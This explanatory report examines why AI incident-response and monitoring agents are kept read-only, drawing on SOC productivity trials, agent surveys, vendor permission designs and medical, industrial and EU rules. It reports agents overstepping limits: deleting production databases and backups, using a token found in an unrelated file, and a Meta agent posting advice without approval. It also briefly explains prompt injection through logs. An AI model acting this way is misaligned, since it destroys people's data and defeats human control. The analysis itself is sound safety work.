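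Those two accuracy figures come from the security team at Elastic, which makes search and security software. The team found that its AI summaries at first slowed analysts down. After the team changed the system, the AI's verdicts matched the analyst's reason for closing the case 92% of the time, up from 60%. Analysts could also check a summary and close the case in one step. Some of that agreement could come from analysts simply accepting the AI's verdict, so 92% may overstate its accuracy.

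Banstola and colleagues tried to reduce the time analysts spend checking results. Their AI companion presents evidence in the format analysts already use for manual reports and takes a screenshot of the web page behind each lookup, so a reader can confirm the result quickly. They concluded that adoption depended more on how easy the output was to verify than on how accurate it was.

Larger studies also report savings of about a third, with similar doubts about the cause. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared organisations' security incidents before and after they adopted Microsoft's assistant, and found that adoption was associated with a 30.13% lower mean time to resolution. All three work for Microsoft, and they caution that other differences between organisations could explain the result. For instance, a company that buys an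 AI assistant may also be hiring analysts. Ndichu and colleagues list smaller studies with savings of 37% in investigation time and 58% in report writing, but they think rigorous evidence on costs and benefits is still limited.

### A 6.5-fold gain that depends on not looking

The most detailed controlled trial of security analysts tested Microsoft's phishing agent and is the likely source of the company's claim of a 6.5-fold improvement. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group saw the emails in the same order but did not know that AI was involved.

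The 6.5-fold figure is the increase in the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identified per minute. Bono calculated it as if they had read only the emails that the agent flagged, because the product closes the rest by itself. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, and the agent had judged all of the originals correctly. With a perfect agent, an analyst would read 12 emails out of 100, so the queue would be about an eighth as long even if nobody read faster. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. He estimates that the gain would be about threefold if the agent were right less often and 20% of the emails were malicious.

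In the experiment itself, analysts read all 25 emails. Those who saw the agent's verdicts took 11% less time than those without AI, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.47). They spent 53% more time on each malicious email and were better at recognising harmless ones. So the agent saved a lot of time by closing emails, but little or none when it only advised people who still read everything.

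Reading every email also gave only limited protection against the AI's mistakes. Bono deliberately labelled some malicious emails as harmless and attached a plausible reason to each. Analysts who saw those verdicts missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without AI missed 17%. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the emails that the agent has cleared, because they will mostly agree with it. But the lower miss rate without AI suggests that a second look can work if the reader doesn't see the verdict first. That second look would use up most of the time saved by closing the emails.

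## Why do vendors and teams stop at reporting?

An AI system that carried out repairs could save time beyond what faster diagnosis saves. Many teams don't let their agents make repairs because they don't think the agents are reliable enough.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 agents in live or pilot use. Of the agents with an answer recorded, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance rather than letting the agent plan it. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately accept less capability in exchange for control, so that their agents stay reliable. Technical performance,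 which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

One of the teams runs a read-only SRE agent that writes bug reports for engineers and cannot modify the live system. At another company, engineers carry out the SRE agent's recommendations themselves. Three other teams let their agents make changes, but only inside a sandbox (an isolated copy or test area), and rule-based checks inspect the result before it reaches the live system.

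The study doesn't report what share of agents are read-only. Limiting an agent's steps doesn't make it read-only, since it can delete a database in one step. Pan and colleagues also recruited partly through their own professional networks, and the models have improved since 2025, so the interviews are better evidence of why teams restrict agents than of how many teams do.

### Fast mistakes on many machines

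Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that, because AI works so quickly and at such scale, its failures can have a far larger blast radius than a human operator's and spread much faster. Their example is draining a cell (sending its traffic elsewhere), which may be safe most of the time but dangerous during a regional peak.

Suppose ten cells share the traffic equally and each runs at 70% of its capacity. If an agent drains one, the other nine rise to about 78%, which they can handle. At a peak, with every cell at 90%, draining one pushes the other nine to 100%. If the agent then mistakes the slowdown for a fault in a second cell and drains that too, the remaining eight would have to run at about 112% of capacity. A person could make the same mistakes, but would probably take several minutes over each, and a colleague might object. If the agent can only report that a cell looks faulty, someone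 has a chance to check how busy the others are before draining the cell.

Long tasks add to the risk. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told the company's 2026 re:Invent conference that nobody would give high-stakes work to an agent with a 35% chance of getting it right. According to TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* (2026), the figure comes from adding up small errors: an agent may need hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds falls to 35% after about 1,050 steps:

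0.999^1,050 ≈ 0.35

If each step is 99.9% reliable, ten steps all succeed about 99% of the time, so a ten-step limit like those in Pan and colleagues' survey avoids most of the failures that accumulate over longer runs. If each step were only 99% reliable, ten steps would all succeed 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. These assumptions are too pessimistic for an investigation, where an agent can follow a bad query with a better one. They are more realistic for an agent that makes changes, because some changes cannot be reversed.

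### Three deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of PocketOS's customers could not find records of people arriving to collect cars. Three months of reservations disappeared, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*. Anthropic, which made the agent's underlying model, had not responded when Geo News published.

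Read-only credentials would have prevented the deletion only if every credential the agent could reach had been read-only. Accounts differ on how it got access. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had been granted access to Railway, the hosting company, through an API key, in which case making that key read-only would have been enough. But if the agent found the token in an unrelated file, as SecureWorld reports, giving it a restricted key would not have stopped it from using that token. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained that Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and did not confine the token to one environment. Either safeguard might have saved the data even though the agent had write access.

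In July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that backups saved only part of the data, and calls the case a lesson in the danger of unlimited permissions. The developer could have prevented this by giving the agent write access to the test database and read-only access to the live one. The agent could still have done its work, but its command would have failed on the live database.

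The same division, which Replit's chief executive promised only afterwards, would have protected the live database that Replit's agent deleted in July 2025.

These agents all had jobs that involved changing things, so making them read-only everywhere would have made them useless. An agent that investigates alarms can do its job without write access, so the restriction limits it much less. That may be the best practical argument for keeping it read-only, because we can't tell from the incidents how often an agent with write access goes wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. But Cyera sells data security, and we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many agents did no damage.

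Backups and rollbacks make many changes reversible, but reversing one change can undo others. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when AI helps a company release dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to the last working version can also remove security patches and bug fixes released since. An agent that rolls back a faulty release could therefore reintroduce a vulnerability that another team had fixed an hour earlier.

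### Who answers for a wrong repair?

At least four companies had a part in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the coding agent, Railway ran the interface that accepted the command, and PocketOS let the agent work within reach of its live data. Crane blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, and said he had contacted lawyers.

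Vendors' terms assign some of the responsibility for an agent in advance. AWS takes responsibility for securing its agent's built-in tools and the infrastructure the agent runs on. Customers are responsible for giving the agent's roles the right permissions, for any tools they add and for making sure the data it reads is trustworthy. A customer that grants too much access will therefore find it hard to blame AWS for what the agent does with it.

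Even inside one company, people may be unable to work out why an agent acted. An article published by CNCF describes an event for senior SREs in Bengaluru, where participants told of agents that confidently fixed the wrong thing and agents whose reasoning nobody could reconstruct afterwards. An engineer can't reproduce a bad repair if the team has since changed the prompt, the vendor has updated the model and nobody saved the data the agent saw. The article recommends recording the prompt, model version and data for every action, along with the hypotheses the agent rejected.

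Approval gates deal with the problem by attaching a person's name to each change. AWS logs which operator approved an action, and when Azure SRE Agent borrows a user's permissions, it names that user in the result. These records identify the approver, but that person may have had less than a minute to judge a proposal based on evidence they had never seen.

When AI is read-only, the engineer who makes a change is still responsible for it, which avoids the question of who answers for a change made by AI. An organisation may also be legally required to have a person decide.

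### Credentials worth stealing

An agent with broad write access is a target for attackers, who can steal its credentials or trick the agent into misusing them. The second method is called prompt injection. The attacker plants text in data the agent reads, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Monitoring agents are exposed to this because outsiders can write some of the data these agents read. For instance, a web server's log may record whatever text a visitor puts in a request.

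Until August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents in customers' cloud accounts, could open tickets and support cases but had no tools for changing anything else. AWS listed this limit among its safeguards against prompt injection, explaining that it stopped malicious instructions from modifying a customer's infrastructure. The safeguard works even if the agent doesn't recognise the attack, because an agent with no tool for deleting servers can't carry out a planted instruction to delete one.

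Papapanagiotou and colleagues object to giving agents the standing access that their developers have, because one bad prompt could then bring down Google's global serving infrastructure. Google instead gives its agents their own identities and grants them permissions only when they need them. Many organisations would struggle to do this for a growing number of agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) cites a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in accounts that belong to software rather than people.

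Read access can also be valuable to an attacker. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. An agent that can read a password may also gain the access that password provides. Microsoft blocks its agent from running any commands, even read-only ones, on Key Vault, the Azure service that stores passwords and keys.

### Too few incidents to prove an agent reliable

The benchmark results give teams reason to hesitate before letting AI make repairs. Even the best models in Cloud-OpsBench would have aimed between a fifth and a third of their repairs at the wrong fault if they had acted on every diagnosis. Some of those repairs would be harmless, but others could do damage, whereas an engineer who reads a wrong report usually loses only some time.

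Products can fail in the same way. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* praises how AWS DevOps Agent gathers evidence, but warns that the agent can confidently name the wrong root cause and advises against applying its fixes blindly.

A company could test an agent on its own past incidents before letting it act, but few companies have had enough incidents to do this. Google has run AI Operator on thousands of incidents and grades its repairs strictly. A rollback counts as correct only if the agent names the exact program and version that experts would have rolled back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require a statistically significant success rate before an agent may act alone on a given kind of incident.

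Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives customers much looser advice. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the patterns that people always approve. A fault that occurs once a week produces four proposals in four weeks. An agent that was wrong three times in ten would still have a 24% chance of getting all four right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The advice is more reasonable for a fault that happens every day, provided that people really examine what they approve.

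Fifteen of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' study evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying instead on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. Coding agents are easier to check because a failed compile or test shows within minutes that the code is wrong. Nobody has a test suite that can confirm, before the repair, that a restart is the right response to a particular outage. This difference helps explain why teams let coding agents write in a sandbox but limit SRE agents on live systems to reporting.

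The lack of a track record should matter less over time, because a reporting agent builds one with every diagnosis an engineer confirms or rejects.

### Less access is easier to sell

A customer's security staff usually have to approve a product before it can connect to live systems. They can check a list of permissions far more easily than they can predict what a language model will do. AccuKnox's *AWS IAM Permissions Reference* gives buyers of its security scanner such a list. It explains each of the 403 permissions and states that none allows writing, deleting or downloading data. The scanner isn't an AI agent, but companies that sell agents need approval from the same staff.

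Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had trouble fitting agents into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements, which limited what the agents could do or where the teams could use them. The five include the team with the read-only SRE agent and the team whose engineers carry out the agent's recommendations. The requirements may have led to these two restrictions, though Pan and colleagues don't say so.

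Garman said customers want data privacy and security problems solved before they build their own agents. If companies can't trust agents, he said, they will only use them for "small, constrained tasks", as TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026) reports. He was about to announce products that address those worries, so he had an interest in stressing them. This doesn't prove that read-only products sell faster, but they probably do, because a vendor whose product acts has to ask a new customer for permission to change its servers.

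### What vendors allow by default

Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent both start with read access and can make changes if an administrator allows it, but they differ in what happens next.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | read-only ("Reader") | read-only |
| To allow changes, an administrator must | give the agent's identity a role that can write | register a role for actions and switch agent actions on |
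| Approval | every infrastructure change in Review mode, none in Autonomous mode | every change |
| Refused even with approval | deletions and all Key Vault commands | deletions, changes to the limits on its own permissions, passing a role to another service, anything not on AWS's list |

An Azure agent with Reader access can't change anything with its own permissions in either mode. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* explains that once an administrator gives the agent Contributor access to a group of resources, it can manage everything in that group apart from the blocked commands. Customers can also put a read-only lock on a resource, which applies to the agent in every mode.

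Having different approval defaults is riskier once the agent has write access. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode even when the agent as a whole is in Review, although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. An administrator might grant Contributor access so that the agent can carry out repairs that people approve in chat. If a colleague later creates an incident plan and keeps the default mode, the agent can restart live services without asking anyone.

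Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about the modes. *Execute Mitigations* recommends a third mode, ReadOnly, for agents that should only monitor, but *Run Modes* lists only the other two. A customer who wants an agent that only reports should therefore rely on the Reader role and be careful about who can grant temporary access.

AWS added write access later and more cautiously. AWS's *What's new* dates the feature, called "directed actions", to 25 August 2026. A user must explicitly ask for the change, and the agent waits until someone approves it. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days later on two deliberately broken networks. In one, the agent found that a route was missing, asked for approval and added it, and the application recovered.

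AWS's standard policy for the role in that test permits nearly every operation outside nine services that manage accounts, identities and credentials. But the agent never receives the role's full permissions. For each approved action, AWS issues temporary credentials restricted to that operation and the resources involved, so an attacker who stole them could do little else.

AWS has since extended the feature. In November 2026 it expanded the actions the agent can take in outside products such as GitHub and PagerDuty, and in December it published instructions for running a whole repair plan one stage at a time, according to AWS's *Document history*. The product is now called AWS Ops Agent.

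Conventional monitoring products need even less access. According to Site24x7's *Policies and permissions*, its monitoring, which is not an AI agent, requires only read-only access to a customer's AWS services. The document recommends the standard policy, which covers all the popular services. Such products had access to customers' systems long before language models could investigate alarms, so vendors that add AI to them can keep the permissions customers have already accepted.

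### Is it only a label or a habit?

Sceptics can argue from that history that "read-only" may be a term vendors use to reassure buyers, or a leftover from when monitoring software could not choose a repair.

The read-only label can mislead. AWS promotes using DevOps Agent to investigate an incident and Kiro's command-line tool to turn the findings into deployed fixes. DevOps Agent may have no write access, but a company that connects the two has built a system that makes changes. If nobody reviews the fix before it is deployed, the agent's permissions offer little protection. When the agent's credentials enforce the restriction, though, a planted instruction or a mistaken diagnosis can't make the agent itself change anything.

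Garman comes closer to blaming habit. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports him as saying that many companies still have people approve each of an agent's actions, and that this limits how useful the technology can be. He was introducing Greenlight, an AWS service that automatically checks an agent's actions against a company's rules, so AWS would gain if customers agreed with him.

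Teams vary the restriction with the risk, which suggests that habit isn't the main reason for it. AI Operator repairs minor incidents alone but asks for approval on critical operations, and the teams in Pan and colleagues' study let agents write where automatic checks could catch mistakes. Cox Automotive paused its wider use of AI to build identity controls and other safeguards, and Delta Air Lines keeps its agents under human supervision, with a switch that can cut off an agent within seconds, as MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports.

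The sceptics are right that the technical reasons don't justify refusing every change. Restarting one of twenty identical copies of a service affects little, is over in a minute, and needs only a narrow credential, so blast radius and lost data aren't good reasons to forbid it. A team may still have too little evidence of the agent's judgement, or may not have agreed who answers for a mistake, but those are reasons to collect the evidence and settle who is responsible.

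It can be hard to tell whether a limit is deliberate or a feature is unfinished. In Takayama's other test, the agent correctly found that a firewall rule was missing and wrote a plan to restore it, but couldn't carry it out because AWS had left that operation off its list of permitted operations. AWS may have excluded the operation deliberately, because adding such a rule opens a path to a database, which an intruder would also want. Or AWS may not have added the operation yet, since the test took place three days after launch.

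## Why do safety rules keep AI in an advisory role?

A company that keeps its monitoring agent read-only because it doubts the agent's judgement can later decide to let it act. It has less freedom where a mistake could injure someone or unfairly deny them a loan, because governments have issued rules and official advice for these cases. These mostly favour AI that advises people over AI that acts, but they define the boundary differently, and some also cover systems that only report.

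### Language models and physical safety

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run physical processes such as power plants, pipelines and water treatment. In December 2025 nine government agencies published joint guidance on using AI in OT, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing, with partners from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

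The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety they mean physical safety, which covers decisions that could hurt people or damage property. They doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and note that a language model can give operators plausible but false information.

That second reason also applies to AI that only advises, because an operator who believes an invented pressure reading may open the wrong valve. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

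The rules are less strict about AI that controls equipment. Operators should "limit" how much AI actively controls without a person involved, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process. Problems can also escalate before anyone notices them. If AI updates the control logic, the plant should define when a person steps in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Recommendations from a more passive system can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, so they get the same review as an engineer's proposal.

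The guidance uses the Purdue model, which sorts industrial computers into levels according to how close they are to the physical process.

| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | supplies data for AI |
| 1 | local controllers | small models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | supervisory systems and operators' screens for one process | models warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
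| 3 | site-wide systems, including databases of past readings | models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5 | business networks | language models and agents analyse plant data alongside business data |

Predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. The agencies don't object to all AI that acts, since the entry for level 1 includes balancing a load, which is an action. A small model with one job and a fixed set of inputs is much easier to test than a language model that can be asked anything.

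### Sending data out so that AI needn't come in

An AI system outside a plant could get plant data by connecting to the plant's network and running queries. Even if its credentials allow only reading, the connection is a risk, because an attacker who takes over the AI system may be able to use the connection to get into the plant's systems.

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer "push-based" designs, where the plant sends data out and the AI reads the copy. When data must reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer through an audited staging area. The AI then doesn't need permanent access to the plant, and attackers can't use the link as a permanent way in.

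A link that carries data only outwards protects a plant better than read-only credentials do, because an agent may find and use other credentials, as happened at PocketOS. If an AI system found a plant password in the exported data, it couldn't use the password over that link.

The disadvantage is that the AI can investigate only the data the plant has already sent. If the plant exports hourly averages, the AI can't look at readings from the ten seconds before a pump failed. Someone inside the plant would have to find those readings and send them.

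One-way transfer also does not keep the exported data secret. The agencies warn that network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams stay useful to attackers for a long time, and that collecting operational data in one place could help someone plan a more targeted attack.

### Thirty days' warning of a generator failure

In the guidance's fictional business case, an organisation wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The model needs past sensor readings and maintenance records. Data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and alarms must give staff enough context to act on. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10%.

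The only risk the agencies list for this case is that staff replace equipment too early. Missing a failure could be worse, especially if the plant has cut back on inspections because staff trust the model. Elsewhere, the agencies do warn that operators who rely on AI may overlook problems it fails to detect.

A second example covers how to supervise a predictive-maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data. The model recommends maintenance, and separate software uses statistical process control to look for outliers in the downtime it predicts. Suppose the predictions for one generator have averaged 10 hours a month, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. A common rule puts the limits three standard deviations either side of the average:

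10 ± 3 × 2 = 4 to 16 hours

If the model suddenly predicts 40 hours, the software flags the prediction. The generator may be deteriorating, a sensor may have failed, or the model may have become less accurate because the plant has changed since training. Engineers can use a log of the model's inputs and outputs to investigate, then decide whether to inspect the generator. The agencies also recommend showing the model's performance on the screens operators already use.

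With 30 days' notice, waiting for a person to check does almost no harm. The delay would be far more harmful if a machine had to stop within a second, but plants already have conventional safety systems for such cases, and these follow fixed logic instead of a language model's judgement.

The guidance is not legally binding. Its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary, so a plant wouldn't break any rule just by ignoring it and letting a language model open valves, though other safety laws might apply. The guidance could still influence what vendors sell. The agencies encourage operators to negotiate contracts that disclose every AI feature and specify when operators can switch those features off. A product that needs only exported data is easier to sell to a buyer who follows this advice than one that needs a connection into the plant.

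### Triage software that must leave the queue intact

In medicine, some of the limits are binding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some that are only software. Federal regulations have a separate category for software that analyses scans and notifies clinicians when an urgent one is ready to read. By definition, this software doesn't mark or highlight any part of the image or remove cases from the reading queue. It runs alongside the standard of care, which remains the default for every case.

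FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software provides no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. A radiologist may learn that a head scan needs attention soon, but not where the software detected a possible bleed.

A similar rule in a security operations centre would let AI move alerts up the queue but not close them. A radiology product that dismissed normal scans, as Microsoft's phishing agent dismisses harmless emails, would fall outside this category.

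Triage software is regulated even if it only notifies clinicians. It is in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and normally needs 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer must also show that the software triages effectively, for example that clinicians review urgent scans sooner. If the software also locates and describes abnormalities, the manufacturer must instead show that readers detect or diagnose disease better with its help. This is usually harder to show, so manufacturers have a reason to stop at triage. Faster review doesn't necessarily benefit patients, however. The LungIMPACT trial found faster reports but no clear change in the time to diagnosis.

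Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt triage software and three types of detection or diagnosis software from premarket review under certain conditions. It filed the petition in October 2025, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

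The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change had made the software less safe or effective, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA rejected this argument. After a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor often can't tell whether the software's warning is right without a biopsy. The FDA also described several years of clearances for one type of detection software. It had put all of those applications on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product.

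The mammogram example is a good reason not to treat human review as a complete safeguard. Review works much better when the reviewer can check the machine's output against other evidence, as an engineer can by opening a log, than when the reviewer has only the same ambiguous image as the machine.

### Exempting software whose reasoning a doctor can check

Some medical software escapes device regulation altogether. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

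1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, prints or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

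To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain which inputs the software uses, how they built and tested it, and which patients their data represents. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the report and the patient's record. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because doctors can't see which information it used, which factors influenced its recommendation, or whether the test data was independent of the training data. Links to evidence like those in the Kiro agent's briefs would answer only some of these objections, because the FDA also wants doctors to be able to judge how well the system works in general.

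The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it considers worse under time pressure. Software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if it can do nothing else.

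Small changes in what the software does can change how the FDA treats it:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| drafts a report summary, with a suggested diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | analyses the image to produce the findings |
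| recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

None of the systems in the table treats a patient. They differ in how urgent the decision is and in whether the software interprets raw images or measurements.

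The left-hand column reflects a change made in January 2026. The FDA holds that software which gives one specific answer, rather than options, fails the third condition. But it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the previous guidance, from 2022, added requirements not found in the law. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

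The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA can change its enforcement policy without a new law. A vendor whose product gives a single answer therefore has less legal certainty than one whose product clearly meets all four conditions.

The exemption gives vendors a strong reason to limit their products to advice. If a product lists options for a non-urgent decision and shows its reasoning, the vendor can sell it without FDA review. The rules also make it more expensive to build software for emergencies, where faster reporting may help patients most, as in the Houston stroke trial. The extra scrutiny is reasonable, since a doctor with two minutes to decide can't check much, but it will probably steer some developers towards less urgent and less important decisions.

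The fourth condition also requires only that the software be meant to let doctors review its recommendations, not that they actually do so. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts could read the agent's reasons and still accepted many of its wrong verdicts. Doctors may check more carefully than those analysts did.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

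Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text with the changes adopted in July 2026. A system can qualify for the exception if its purpose is one of these:

- to perform a narrow procedural task
- to improve the result of work a person has already completed
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
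- to do preparatory work for an assessment

In hiring, software that converts applications to a standard format would probably count as procedural, and software that collects each applicant's certificates in one file as preparatory. A tool that summarises each application in a paragraph is harder to classify. It looks preparatory, but if it leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, the omission may determine who gets an interview.

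The exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data, for example to predict how well they will do a job. Software that scores applicants in this way is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application and makes every decision.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It has to document this assessment before putting the system on the market and give the documentation to the authorities on request. Providers therefore have an incentive to design their products as preparatory tools, or at least to describe them that way. The description won't help if the authorities find that the product materially influences decisions.

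AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category by excluding AI used only for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation, provided those uses are unrelated to safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that whether a system has a safety function depends on what its provider intends it to do.

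An AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it can't act. For example, if an AI system that warns operators of overheating fails to do so, the machine may catch fire. Being unable to switch the machine off therefore doesn't keep the system out of the high-risk category.

Vendors have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, and until August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments delayed the duties by 16 and 12 months respectively, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. Until the duties apply, it will be hard to know how strictly authorities will read "materially influencing".

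### SCHUFA: a score that counted as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has already ruled on a company that only supplied scores, under an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends it to lenders, but doesn't grant or refuse loans itself. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court had to decide whether SCHUFA's score could itself be such a decision.

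In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It didn't help SCHUFA that the bank made the final decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* adds that even if bank staff were involved, they followed the scores in nearly every case.

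The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. Someone subject to an automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that had calculated it would have no duty to explain it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, under the ruling, Article 22 applies to the credit agency as well as the lender. A vendor's legal duties can therefore depend on how customers use its product, which the vendor may not be able to see or control.

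The ruling didn't ban credit scores. Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions authorised by national law, and the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied, according to the law firm Michalsons.

Article 22 is unlikely to affect most of the monitoring systems described so far, because it protects people, not servers. But a bank might use read-only AI to score each customer's transactions for fraud, and have staff decide whether to close the account. If they close 98 of every 100 accounts that the AI flags, a court could treat the score as the decision, even though the AI has no permission to close accounts. The same could happen if an employer dismissed nearly everyone a security tool identified as an insider threat.

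A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show that staff are careless. If the AI is right 98% of the time, staff who investigate every case thoroughly will agree with it about 98% of the time, and staff who approve everything will agree 100%. The bank would therefore need other evidence that its staff make the decisions. It could record their reasons, or insert some cases with deliberately wrong scores, as Bono did with emails, and count how many they catch. Even good results might not be enough, because the ruling depends on how strongly the bank draws on the score, and careful staff may draw on an accurate score very strongly.

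## What can go wrong when the AI cannot act?

An AI system with read-only credentials can't change anything itself, but a person can still act on its mistakes, and that person may have far more access than anyone would have given the AI.

### A wrong answer on a Meta forum

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. An employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale, according to Landymore in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*.

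The agent that headlines called "rogue" posted without permission, so it wasn't strictly read-only, but a person made the change that exposed the data. Meta's spokesperson said the agent had done nothing except answer a question. Google's AI Alert also adds findings to alerts before anyone reviews them, so an ordinary reporting system could mislead someone in the same way.

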